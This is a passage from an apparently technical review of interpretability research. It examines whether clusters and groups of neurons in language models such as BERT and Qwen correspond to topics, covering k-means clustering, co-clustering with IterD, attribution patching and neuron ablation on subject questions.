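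Fleiss' kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. These values probably overstate how well the annotators agreed with one another, because Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with the consolidated labels, which that annotator's answers had helped to determine. Raw agreement on the first question was 92 per cent, but two people who each answered "yes" at random 87 per cent of the time would agree on about 77 per cent of clusters.

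### Matching clusters to existing categories

Annotating all 12 layers by hand was impractical, so Dalvi and colleagues also compared the clusters with existing word categories automatically. They counted a match when at least 90 per cent of the words in a cluster had the same tag. In BERT's final layer, 30 per cent of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23 per cent matched a pattern of capital letters. Only 10 per cent matched a semantic tag such as "person", and 4 per cent matched a category from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of clusters matching a part of speech rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

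These shares are much lower than 87 per cent, partly because many clusters that made sense to the annotators spanned several official categories. One cluster contained several forms of various verbs, which the fine-grained scheme treats as different parts of speech.

Sajjad and colleagues applied the same rule to seven models. Averaged over layers, 47 per cent of clusters matched at least one category in the same version of BERT, 44 per cent in XLNet and 72 per cent in XLM-R, a multilingual model. They suggest that training on many languages makes a model learn more linguistic properties. They also point out that multilingual models split words into smaller pieces and that their lower layers then group words that share a piece, which explains a large part of the difference. Up to 48 per cent of a model's clusters matched a letter sequence of this kind, so a higher match rate doesn't show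 that the clusters are closer to topics.

Like purity, the 90 per cent rule favours tiny clusters. One that contains only "good" and "great" matches "adjective" perfectly. Sajjad and colleagues use this example to explain why they avoided large numbers of tiny clusters. (Their printed formula divides by the size of the human category, not of the cluster, but under that definition a cluster would need to contain nearly every adjective in the data, so the example and the results must rest on cluster size.)

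The matches change from layer to layer in a fairly consistent way:

| Part of the model | Categories that match best |
|---|---|
| Lowest layers | Shared letter sequences, suffixes, WordNet and psychological word lists |
| Middle and upper layers | Parts of speech, phrase structure, capital letters |
| Last layers | No consistent leader |

Groups of words with similar meanings, such as words for religion or parts of the face, appear in the lower layers alongside groups with similar spelling. Sajjad and colleagues explain that this happens because WordNet and the psychological lists give a word the same category wherever it occurs, and the input layer likewise contains no information about context. In higher layers, context changes each word's activations, and the clusters follow its role in the sentence more closely. The last layer may therefore not be the best place to start looking for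 topics.

### Telling real clusters from decoys

More recent models produce similar clusters. An informal experiment used about 25 million token activations from the twentieth layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The experimenter used k-means to group a sample of one million activations into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. The first 64 included clusters of adjectives, verbs, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns later divided into objects, spaces, concepts and groups of people.

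To test whether the clusters were coherent, the experimenter gave an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 short passages, each with one token marked. One set contained the 20 passages closest to the centre of a single cluster, and the other contained one passage from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to pick the single-cluster set. It chose correctly in about 97 per cent of 500 trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy was already close to this with 64 clusters. It was about 79 per cent when features from a sparse autoencoder were used instead of clusters.

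The experimenter acknowledges that the comparison between the two methods was uneven. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidate passages, and the judge saw only the top 0.01 per cent. Each of the 65,536 features had only about 39 candidates, so the judge saw the top half, including many weak examples. A fair test would draw passages from the same percentile range for both methods.

The 97 per cent result shows that the most central members of a cluster have something in common that a language model can recognise, but not that they share a topic. If all 20 marked tokens are "in", the judge can find the real set without understanding any of the passages. Several clusters did consist of the word "in", one after verbs, one in medical writing and one at the start of sentences. Passages grouped only by their marked word might do just as well, but the clusters weren't compared with them.

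The decoys were also easy to spot, since each came from a different cluster. Splitting the verb cluster put "is", "was", "are" and "be" in both halves, so the split seems to have no clear meaning. Both halves could still pass the test, because each is easy to distinguish from a random mixture. Decoys from the other half would show whether a split is meaningful, and passages from the middle of a cluster would show whether its theme extends beyond the best examples.

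### Clusters and the categories people use

A stricter comparison starts from categories people already use. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They extracted the numbers that represent each item in more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights, ran k-means with as many clusters as there were human categories, and compared the clusters with those categories.

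The researchers' main measure was adjusted mutual information (AMI), which corrects normalised mutual information for chance. The average AMI across models was about 0.45 for the fixed numbers that represent each word before the first layer, and about 0.55 at the best layer. The second figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer using the same human categories they scored it against. Different random starts for k-means hardly changed the results.

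The clusters match everyday categories well above chance but far from perfectly. Surprisingly, an old version of BERT with 340 million weights scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, methods from the early 2010s that give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it appears near, came close to the best layers of current models. Much of the agreement with human categories therefore doesn't require sensitivity to context, which is the main advantage of activations over word counts.

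The match was weaker inside the categories, where people consider some items more typical than others. A robin, for example, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues correlated people's typicality ratings with how close each item lay to the name of its category. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. The layers with the best clusters matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did. If texts behave like words here, a text's position within a cluster will be a poor guide to how well it represents the topic, even when the cluster as a whole is right.

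### How clusters depart from topics

The mismatches have different causes, which would affect the labels of texts differently. Most of the examples below come from the two studies of BERT and similar models. The "trump" example comes from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024), which used the same clustering method.

| What the members share | Example | Likely effect on text labels |
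|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Words that contain "ace" | Unrelated texts get the same label |
| Grammar | Superlatives that end in "-est" | The label follows the style of writing |
| One sense of a word | "Trump" as a verb, as a surname and in the names of towers, in separate clusters | Helpful if the senses belong to different topics |
| A finer distinction than people usually make | Decimal numbers as percentages or as sums of money | One topic is spread over several labels |
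| A broader class than the official scheme | Place names together with adjectives such as "Parisian" | Either a useful merger or a loss of detail |
| A link with no common name | "Mothers", "granny" and "aunt" with "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" | Any short name fits only some of the members |

The last example is the hardest to deal with. Dalvi and colleagues call the cluster "feminine roles", although the sentences often don't indicate the person's sex. One praises the "good housekeeping" of welfare staff. The cluster reflects an association in BERT's training data. An annotator who named it "family" or "domestic work" would reasonably describe half of it.

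Two models can also group the same word differently. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues trained XLM-R and another model, RoBERTa, on the same data to tag parts of speech. For one input that both models tagged correctly, XLM-R's cluster was large and contained many words from finance and economics, while RoBERTa's was small and contained mostly units of measurement. Only XLM-R's cluster looks like a topic, so a topic label could depend on which model a researcher used.

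The same researchers also clustered whole sentences, using a special token whose numbers represent the full input. After the model was trained on film reviews, the final layer's clusters corresponded most closely to whether a review was positive or negative, so training for a task can make clusters follow that task. Nearly all the texts were about films, so the result is little evidence of how well clusters would match topics in a mixed collection.

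### From clusters of words to labels for texts

Word clusters can label a text in much the same way as latent Dirichlet allocation does. If 30 of an article's 100 words fall in a football cluster and 10 in a law cluster, those counts serve as its topic shares. Thompson and Mimno used this approach in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* (2020) and found that plain k-means on word occurrences gave results very similar to latent Dirichlet allocation. The method worked well for BERT and GPT-2 but not for RoBERTa, whose design is close to BERT's.

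Not every clustering method allows this last step. Some produce lists of topic words but no topic shares for documents, according to *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024). Others assign each vocabulary word to a single cluster, as Sia and colleagues did in *Tired of Topic Models?* (2020), so "goal" can't belong to both football and business. On Reuters news, their clusters included locations and corporate positions, while latent Dirichlet allocation mostly found topics about wealth and profits.

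Locations and job titles are categories of words rather than subjects of articles. Words in the same category can often replace one another, like "Paris" and "Tokyo", whereas words on the same topic tend to occur together, like "match", "goal" and "season". Producing similar activations for words that fit the same gaps should help a model predict words, which may be why so many of its clusters contain names, numbers and verb forms. This would also explain how a cluster can be coherent but reveal little about a text's topic.

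Dalvi and colleagues first labelled new words by assigning each one to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. They trained a classifier instead, which reached a precision of 75 per cent.

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had a related problem with cluster centres that move as new data arrive. These centres often drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the points. Her method gives each cluster a fixed representative, called an exemplar. A new activation joins the nearest exemplar if it lies within a set distance, and otherwise becomes an exemplar itself. The distance threshold and the data determine the number of clusters, and the result depends on the order in which the data arrive. Across five orders, the average similarity between matched clusters was at least 0.80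 for the most stable fifth and at most 0.62 for the least stable fifth, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

She tested whether such clusters could detect 500 named concepts in short texts, using Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google. For each concept, she used 144 labelled texts to choose the best of 5,796 clusters. She then scored each of 72 new texts by how close its nearest token was to that cluster's mean. The measure was the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

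The clusters averaged 0.937, better than the sparse autoencoder features Rumbelow compared them with, but only slightly better than a classifier that used only word counts, which scored 0.931. That classifier learned a separate rule for each concept from the labelled texts, whereas Rumbelow used the labels only to pick a cluster, so the clusters achieved their score with less supervision. The score fell to 0.889 with a coarser division into 226 clusters, which is closer to the size of an ordinary topic list.

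## How can neuron groups and topics be found together without labels?

Co-clustering groups the table's rows (neurons) and columns (texts) at the same time, so each group of neurons comes with the texts that activate it, and nobody has to label the texts first. Ordinary clustering groups only the neurons or only the texts. Yu and colleagues applied co-clustering to whole language models. Earlier researchers also grouped neurons by function, but they chose the functions themselves.

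### Functions that researchers chose

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied two Google models, T5 and Switch Transformer. They assembled 576 questions about short texts, each with two possible answers. Of these, 529 asked which of two senses a word had, 39 asked whether a statement of fact was true, and 8 came from standard language tasks.

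They scored every neuron on every question by average precision. For each score, the texts are ranked by the neuron's activation, from highest to lowest. At each text where the answer is "yes", the share of "yes" texts so far is recorded, and the score is the average of these shares. If the first and third of four ranked texts are "yes" texts, the neuron scores (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83.

The researchers then asked whether neurons that are good at the same kind of question belong to the same groups. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, so its designers divided its neurons into blocks, called experts, before training. T5 has no such blocks, so Zhang and colleagues split its layers into groups of correlated neurons after training. This required no labels and did not change the model's computation. They took the best 1 per cent of a layer's neurons for each question and called a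 group "functional" if it held more of these neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001). They also ran the test on random groups of the same size.

| Share of groups that count as functional | T5, random groups | T5, correlated groups | Switch, random groups | Switch, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25% | 34% | 23% | 35% |
| Facts | 6% | 21% | 5% | 26% |
| Tasks | 1% | 12% | 0.3% | 22% |

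Only about one random group in a thousand should pass the test, but for word senses about a quarter did. The test assumes that the best neurons for each question are independent of those for the others, but the same neurons do well on many questions. Word senses are the closest of the three to topics, and the real groups beat the random ones by the smallest ratio on word senses.

Zhang and colleagues also added noise to some of T5's groups. Disturbing a tenth of the groups in the last four layers, about 3 per cent of all groups in the model, lowered average accuracy on language tasks by nearly 30 per cent, to about the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6 per cent, disturbing whole groups harmed performance more than disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons. This suggests that the neurons in a group work together.

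In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two newer chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on seven kinds of instruction: coding, maths, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. For each kind, they selected the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest average precision. The translation and linguistics sets shared more neurons than two random sets of this size would, which is about 5 per cent. Setting the neurons for one kind to zero mostly harmed predictions on texts of that kind. But zeroing Llama's knowledge neurons or Mistral's translation neurons harmed predictions on all kinds of text, possibly because those sets included neurons that are active on nearly every input.

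Yu and colleagues say that these sets overlap considerably, and give this as a reason to look for groups that don't. Their claim is stronger than that of Xiao and colleagues, who describe the neurons for different functions as distinctly different and discuss only the overlap between translation and linguistics. A better reason to avoid choosing functions in advance is that a researcher who scores neurons on seven functions can only find neurons for those seven, even if the model's neurons are grouped differently.

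### One objective for neurons and texts

Yu and colleagues start from the table of neurons and texts, rescaled so that each row has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. (The formula in their appendix subtracts the standard deviation instead of the mean, but this is probably a misprint, since they describe the standard rescaling.) A positive value therefore means that the neuron is more active on that text than on average.

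The method divides the neurons into K groups, U₁ to U_K, and the texts into K groups, S₁ to S_K, and pairs each U_k with S_k. Every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one group, and no group may be empty. Each pair corresponds to a block of |U_k| × |S_k| cells in the table, where |U_k| is the number of neurons in U_k and |S_k| is the number of texts in S_k.

A good division should have high values inside the blocks. Activation modularity, ξ, is the average value in all the blocks taken together:

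ξ = (sum of the values in all K blocks) / (number of cells in all K blocks)

A single block that covers the whole table would score 0, because every row averages zero. But maximising ξ alone can produce one very large group and many tiny ones, so Yu and colleagues add a balance score:

B = K / (1/(|U₁||S₁|) + … + 1/(|U_K||S_K|))

The balance score B is the harmonic mean of the block sizes, so small blocks lower it sharply. It is 100 for two blocks of 100 cells, but 1.99 for blocks of 199 cells and 1 cell. The objective is L = ξ × B.

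There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the researchers use an algorithm called IterD (for "iterative decoupling"):

1. Start from a rough division, such as one from k-means.
2. Keep the text groups fixed. Take each neuron in turn, work out L with that neuron in each of the K groups, and move it to the best one before going on to the next neuron.
3. Keep the new neuron groups fixed and do the same for each text.
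4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round moves nothing.

No move lowers L, and the number of possible divisions is finite, so the algorithm must eventually stop, though not necessarily at the best division.

### A case with four neurons and four texts

In this invented table, neurons 1 and 2 respond to two texts about code, and neurons 3 and 4 respond to two poems. Each row already has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

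| | Code text 1 | Code text 2 | Poem 1 | Poem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron 4 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The correct division has two blocks of four cells, and every cell in them is +1. So ξ is 1, B is 2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4, and L is 1 × 4 = 4.

Suppose neuron 2 is in the poetry group by mistake. The code block then has two cells, both +1. The poetry block has six cells, four of them +1 and two −1. The eight values add up to 4, so ξ is 0.5. The balance score is 2 / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3, and L is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. IterD moves neuron 2 back when its turn comes, because this raises L from 1.5 to 4. After that, any single move would lower L, so IterD stops at the correct answer.

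IterD can fail if it starts from a bad division. Suppose one group begins with neurons 1 and 3, code text 1 and poem 1, and the other group has the rest. The positive and negative values in each block cancel, so L is 0. Moving any one neuron or text still leaves L at 0, so IterD stays at this division.

The balance score causes another problem when the true groups differ in size. Suppose that neuron 1 responds only to code text 1, and the other three neurons respond to the other three texts. After rescaling, neuron 1 has a value of 1.73 on its own text and −0.58 on the rest, and the other neurons have the opposite signs. The correct division scores 0.69 × 1.8 = 1.25. If we wrongly move code text 2 into the small group, ξ falls to 0.58 but B rises to 3, so L is 1.73. The wrong division scores higher because its blocks are closer in size. Replacing each neuron and text with a thousand copies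 would not fix this, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

### Results on three Qwen models

Yu and colleagues tested IterD on three chat models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. The texts came from Infinity-Instruct, a collection of chat instructions built from over 100 million open-source ones, according to *Infinity Instruct* (2025). Yu and colleagues drew 1,200 texts from each of Xiao and colleagues' seven categories. They used 7,000 of the 8,400 texts to find the groups and train the classifiers, and kept 1,400 for testing.

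The researchers compared IterD with k-means, a faster variant of k-means, agglomerative clustering, spectral clustering and spectral co-clustering. Spectral clustering treats the items as a network of similarities and cuts it where the links are weak. Spectral co-clustering, the closest of these methods to IterD, does the same with a network that links rows to columns. Inderjit Dhillon developed it in 2001 to group words and documents together.

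The table below gives results for the largest model. L is in millions, and accuracy is the share of unseen texts that a linear support vector classifier assigned to the right category using only their group scores. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14.

| K | k-means: L | k-means: accuracy | Spectral co-clustering: L | Spectral co-clustering: accuracy | IterD: L | IterD: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
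| 5 | 29.6 | 0.560 | 43.9 | 0.543 | 64.6 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 0.736 | 16.9 | 0.665 | 25.2 | 0.775 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 0.791 | 7.7 | 0.743 | 13.8 | 0.821 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.800 | 4.3 | 0.762 | 9.0 | 0.821 |

IterD had the highest L for every model and every K, but this is weak evidence because IterD maximises L and the other methods don't. If it starts from a k-means division, its L can't end up lower than that division's. Most of its lead also comes from balance. At K = 20, the average value inside the blocks is 1.01 for IterD and 0.90 for k-means, while the balance scores are 8.9 million and 0.5 million. A few very small k-means groups would be enough to produce the gap in balance.

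L is also a poor guide to how much the groups reveal about the categories. Spectral co-clustering scored better than k-means on L at all four values of K but was less accurate each time. L can't help a researcher choose K either, because adding more blocks makes each one smaller, which lowers L.

The balance scores show how strongly the objective pushes towards equal sizes. The 7-billion model has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons. If these neurons and the 7,000 texts were divided into five equal pairs, each block would have about 148.5 million cells. IterD's balance score is close to that, at 145.2 million. It would be surprising if each of the model's functions really used the same number of neurons. Equal groups of texts were plausible here, though, because the researchers had drawn the same number from each category. In a news archive with ten times as many sports reports as court reports,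 the same objective could split up the sports reports or group some of them with the court reports.

At K = 5, the average value in the blocks is 0.445 standard deviations above the neurons' usual level. For a table of the same size filled with independent random numbers, a standard bound suggests that no division into five equal pairs could raise this average above about 0.07. The high values must therefore reflect some property that the texts in a group share, which may or may not be a topic.

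The classifier results are better evidence, because IterD doesn't use the categories. It had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations of model, classifier and K, but its lead shrinks as K grows in all three models. For the largest model, the lead over k-means falls from 6.9 percentage points at K = 5 to 2.1 points at K = 20, or 30 of the 1,400 test texts. With 20 scores to combine, a classifier can recover the categories fairly well from almost any reasonable grouping. Yu and colleagues didn't test random groups, the control that was so informative in Zhang and colleagues' study, so it is unknown how well a classifier could do with them. They also report only one figure for each setting and don't indicate how much it would vary between runs.

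### Categories of task

Even perfect accuracy would be little evidence that the neuron groups match topics, because six of the seven categories are mainly kinds of task and the other contains most subject areas. Xiao and colleagues built the categories from the dataset's much finer labels. Their "knowledge" category combines 17 of these, including law, physics, economics, literature, clinical medicine and religious studies. A classifier could label every text correctly even if the neuron groups did not distinguish a question about contract law from one about the liver.

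The researchers also discarded every text that belonged to more than one category. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it removes the hardest tests of an exclusive grouping, such as a request to translate the comments in a program. K was never 7, so the experiment could not have found a one-to-one match between groups and categories.

The names that a language model gave the groups point the same way. Yu and colleagues print its reply for one set of five groups in their appendix:

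- instructions that assign the model a persona or task
- short, direct queries
- content in languages other than English
- creative writing
- competitive programming problems

Programming is arguably a subject, but the other four describe a request's form, language or purpose. A few lines of code could pick out the short queries and the non-English texts without a language model. Short texts may form a group for a purely statistical reason, since averages over a few tokens vary more than averages over many and are more often extreme. According to the appendix, the neurons of the "Information Retrieval" and "Direct Queries" groups in the 3-billion model are concentrated in layers 1 and 2. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that simple functions need little processing. But in BERT and similar models, clusters in the lowest layers often reflected spelling, so these groups may be responding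 to the wording of short requests.

Training the same classifier on word counts, or on just the length and language of each text, could settle part of this by showing how much the neuron groups add. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes such a baseline. They don't report any human check either, so we don't know whether readers would agree with the names or sort the texts the same way. Yu and colleagues say that all the groups correspond to functions people would recognise, but this claim rests on the language model's descriptions and their own reading of them.

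Co-clustering always seems to find categories of text, because it has to pair every neuron group with some texts. Shilov and colleagues instead grouped neurons by their joint influence on predictions, so a group didn't have to represent any category of text. They then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort the groups by what they did. Only 9 per cent were about topics, such as a group that promotes football vocabulary, and these accounted for 3 per cent of the prompts that the classified groups helped to explain. Common phrases made up 42 per cent of the groups. The method favours phrases and grammar, and Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate. Still, the result suggests that topics are a small part of what neuron groups do when the groups are found without searching for topics.

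### One group or several

Limiting each text to one group does limited harm, since a researcher can still use the text's other group scores to give it a second label. This remedy works less well for neurons. If a neuron responds equally to maths and code and IterD puts it in the maths group, it raises the maths score of every program and never contributes to the code score. One such neuron hardly matters in a group of 50,000, but there may be many. Zhang and colleagues found neurons that were useful for quite different kinds of questions, such as fact checking and language tasks. The researcher can find these neurons afterwards by checking each neuron's activation on the other text groups, but the errors they cause will remain in the group scores unless she recalculates them.

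Requiring every neuron to have a group may be just as harmful. Xiao and colleagues concluded that only a small subset of neurons was closely tied to each of their seven functions. With five groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, IterD has to place about 106,000 neurons in each, and a plain average gives the least specific neurons the same weight as the most specific. A method could instead leave out the least specific neurons or give them less weight.

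Shilov and colleagues describe the same problem in their own method, which also puts each neuron in one group. It can separate neurons that work together, and it counts a neuron with several roles towards only one of them. They partly avoided this by running the method at six levels of detail and pooling the results, so that a neuron could belong to a different group at each level. The pooled groups explained part of the prediction on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with at most 5.7 per cent for any single level. Some of this gain probably comes from having groups of different sizes rather than from overlap.

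A more thorough solution is to replace membership with weights. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) does this with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activation table A as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ Z × Y

Each column of Z is a feature, with a positive or negative weight for every neuron in the layer. Each column of Y gives the amount of each feature in one input, and these amounts can't be negative. Suppose a sport feature gives a weight of 1 to neurons 1 and 2, and a law feature gives a weight of 1 to neurons 2 and 3. An input with 0.6 of sport and 0.5 of law should have activations of 0.6, 1.1 and 0.5 on the three neurons. Neuron 2 belongs fully to both features, and the input is a mixture of the two, like a document in latent Dirichlet allocation.

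The older nonnegative version of this method requires every activation to be zero or more, which rules out the raw activations of many current models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the semi-nonnegative version has produced features competitive with those of sparse autoencoders in small tests, but there are still few large-scale comparisons.

Features are harder to interpret than IterD groups, which are lists of neurons, because a feature gives every neuron in the layer a weight and a person has to decide which weights are large enough to matter. Different pairs of tables can also reproduce the same activations almost equally well, so a researcher would need to run the factorisation several times and keep only the features that reappear.

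## Which neurons respond to a known topic, and what happens when they are silenced?

Researchers can start with texts whose topics people have already labelled, instead of co-clustering first and then working out what the neuron groups mean. To find a biology group, they score every neuron on the biology texts, rank the neurons, and keep the top fraction. They can then silence the group by setting its activations to zero or a replacement value, and see what the model can no longer do. This tests whether the model uses the group, which clustering can't show.

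The outcome of silencing neurons depends heavily on how researchers score them. Some rank neurons by activation and others by their estimated effect on the model's answer, and the two rankings can select quite different neurons.

### Ranking neurons by activation

The simplest score is a neuron's average activation on the topic's texts, but neurons that are highly active on all texts also score well. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) ranked dimensions of the hidden state (the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next), rather than feed-forward neurons, by their average size on school exam questions. In Gemma-2-2B-it, the same dimension ranked first for both biology and mathematics. The fourth dimension on the biology list responded most strongly to words such as "the", "is" and "to". The seventh seemed more related to biology, with "ATP", "respiration" and "phosphorylation"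 among its top words.

The ranking still found dimensions that affect accuracy. Roh and colleagues also set each dimension to zero in turn and measured the loss of accuracy on each subject. On average, the 100 most active dimensions included 89 per cent of the ten whose zeroing lowered accuracy the most. However, zeroing a dimension that the model needs for every question will lower accuracy a lot in every subject, so this is not evidence that the dimensions are specific to a topic.

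A better score compares each neuron's activity across topics. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, averaged the absolute value of each neuron's activation over a text, as Yu and colleagues did, then calculated the share of the neuron's total activity that came from each topic. With four topics, a neuron with no preference has a share of 25 per cent for each. They looked for neurons with a share above 60 per cent for one topic, which means the neuron is more than 4.5 times as active on that topic as on the average of the other three.

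In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, none of the 939,008 neurons passed this test for four groups of school and university subjects. For 99 per cent of the neurons, the highest share was below 39 per cent. When the four categories were English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons passed.

This is strong evidence that neurons separate languages more sharply than subjects, but it does not rule out subject labels. Averages of absolute values are rarely close to zero, so even a neuron with a clear preference can have a modest share. A simple classifier using the models' activations could still identify the subject group with more than 85 per cent accuracy.

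### Ranking neurons by their effect on the answer

A highly active neuron may have no influence on the model's output. Researchers measure a neuron's influence with activation patching. They run the model on two versions of a prompt with different correct answers, then rerun one version with that neuron's activation copied from the other and see how much the answer changes. Each neuron needs a separate run, and a model with 70 billion weights can have over two million neurons.

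Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. The score for each neuron is

score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. One backward pass through the network calculates it for every neuron.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". The numbers below are invented.

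| | "The keys…" | "The key…" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ranking the neurons by activation puts A first and C last, while attribution patching selects only C. Neuron A affects the verb but is equally active on both prompts, so it can't make the verb singular on one and plural on the other. Neuron B detects the plural but doesn't affect which verb the model produces.

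The score is only an estimate because it is calculated as if the effect grew in a straight line. If C's influence levelled off after the first quarter of a unit, its true effect would be 0.1, not 0.4. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to non-linear steps later in the network, not to the neuron itself. They estimate how strongly the effect curves and divide that estimate by the original score. If the ratio is close to 1, the score may be badly wrong or even have the wrong sign.

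The accuracy of attribution patching varies. In a test on connections between parts of a model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak correlation between the estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true size. *AtP* (2024) describes cases where positive and negative effects cancel, so that an important component gets a score near zero. Most of the error may come from a few components. In an experiment on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80 per cent of it to four components. Researchers can use attribution patching to shortlist neurons, but they still need to silence those neurons to check the shortlist.

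### Neurons for school subjects

The study closest to topic labelling is *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025). The researchers looked for the neurons that helped an older model, Llama-2-7B, answer each of 552 exam questions in biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography.

They turned every question into a multiple-choice one, so the model had to produce only a letter, and shuffled the options so that no letter was always correct. They then selected neurons in three steps:

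1. Raise each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 16 steps, average the gradient of the correct answer's probability over the steps, and multiply it by the activation. This is less vulnerable to curved effects than a single gradient.
2. Reduce the scores of neurons that turn up for many questions, by multiplying each score by log(number of questions / (number of questions where the neuron turns up + 1)). With 552 questions, the multiplier is 4.7 for a neuron that turns up in four of them and 1.2 for one that turns up in 165.
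3. Keep the top 20 and remove any neuron that turns up in more than 30 per cent of the questions.

This left about 13 of the model's roughly 352,000 neurons per question. The last step removed neurons that promoted option letters, punctuation, names of months and words such as "and".

To test the selected neurons, Chen and colleagues doubled their activations or set them to zero. They measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer, then divided it by the change the same neurons caused on questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means the neurons affect their own question no more than the unrelated ones.

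| How the neurons were selected | Ratio when doubled | Ratio when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| By activation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| By effect, with step 1 only | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| By effect, with steps 1 and 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| By effect, with all three steps | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Ranking neurons by activation did no better than chance on this measure. But ranking them by effect did barely better when Chen and colleagues set the neurons to zero, until they corrected for neurons that many questions share. They didn't apply the same corrections to the activation ranking, so some of its disadvantage may come from shared neurons rather than from the use of activations.

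The dozen selected neurons gave limited control over the answers. Doubling their activations corrected 12.6 per cent of wrong answers, and setting them to zero made 18.2 per cent of right answers wrong. For neurons chosen by activation, the figures were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent.

These neurons are tied to particular questions, not necessarily to a whole subject. A set that helps the model answer a question about respiration might be no help with one about genetics, and comparing it with questions from unrelated fields can't reveal this. When Chen and colleagues pooled the neurons for each subject, the pools overlapped considerably, at rates from 0.35 for mathematics and geography to 0.49 for biology and geography. For six languages, the rates were only 0.02 to 0.13.

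They also report "visible localized regions" for the subjects in the model's middle layers, based on heatmaps with layers on one axis and neuron numbers on the other. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections would not change what the model does. A concentration in certain layers is still meaningful, but a patch of neighbouring neurons within a layer is not like a region of the brain.

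In a last test, Chen and colleagues predicted the answers to new questions from the activity of each subject's pooled neurons. Accuracy was 96 per cent for biology, 67 per cent for chemistry and 89 per cent for geography, close to the model's normal scores of 96, 71 and 89 per cent. This shows that the neurons carry information about answers, but not that someone could use them to tell a chemistry text from a biology text.

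Armstrong and colleagues tested whole subjects by silencing the 2 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference for each one. They subtracted the damage caused by silencing the same number of random neurons. On average, a subject's accuracy fell by 0.12 to 0.18 when its own neurons were silenced (12 to 18 percentage points if accuracy runs from 0 to 1, as seems likely) and by 0.03 to 0.08 when another subject's were. Silencing a subject's own neurons did up to 2.4 times as much damage as silencing another subject's, which is weak selectivity, though they describe the pattern as flat. For languages and code, the ratio was at least 37.

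One of the four subjects, "elementary science", is also a poor example of a topic. It consists of all the questions from two test collections, so its neurons may respond to the style of those tests. Its content also overlaps with that of the biomedical group.

### Forty-six tasks in four kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues found much clearer separation than either study of school subjects, but their categories are kinds of reasoning that rely on different networks in the human brain.

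| Domain | Tasks | Example of an original and an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses stand" / "The actress stands" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 / 130 − 129 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in the bath / an iron chain in a swimming pool |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition / Ali lost the competition |

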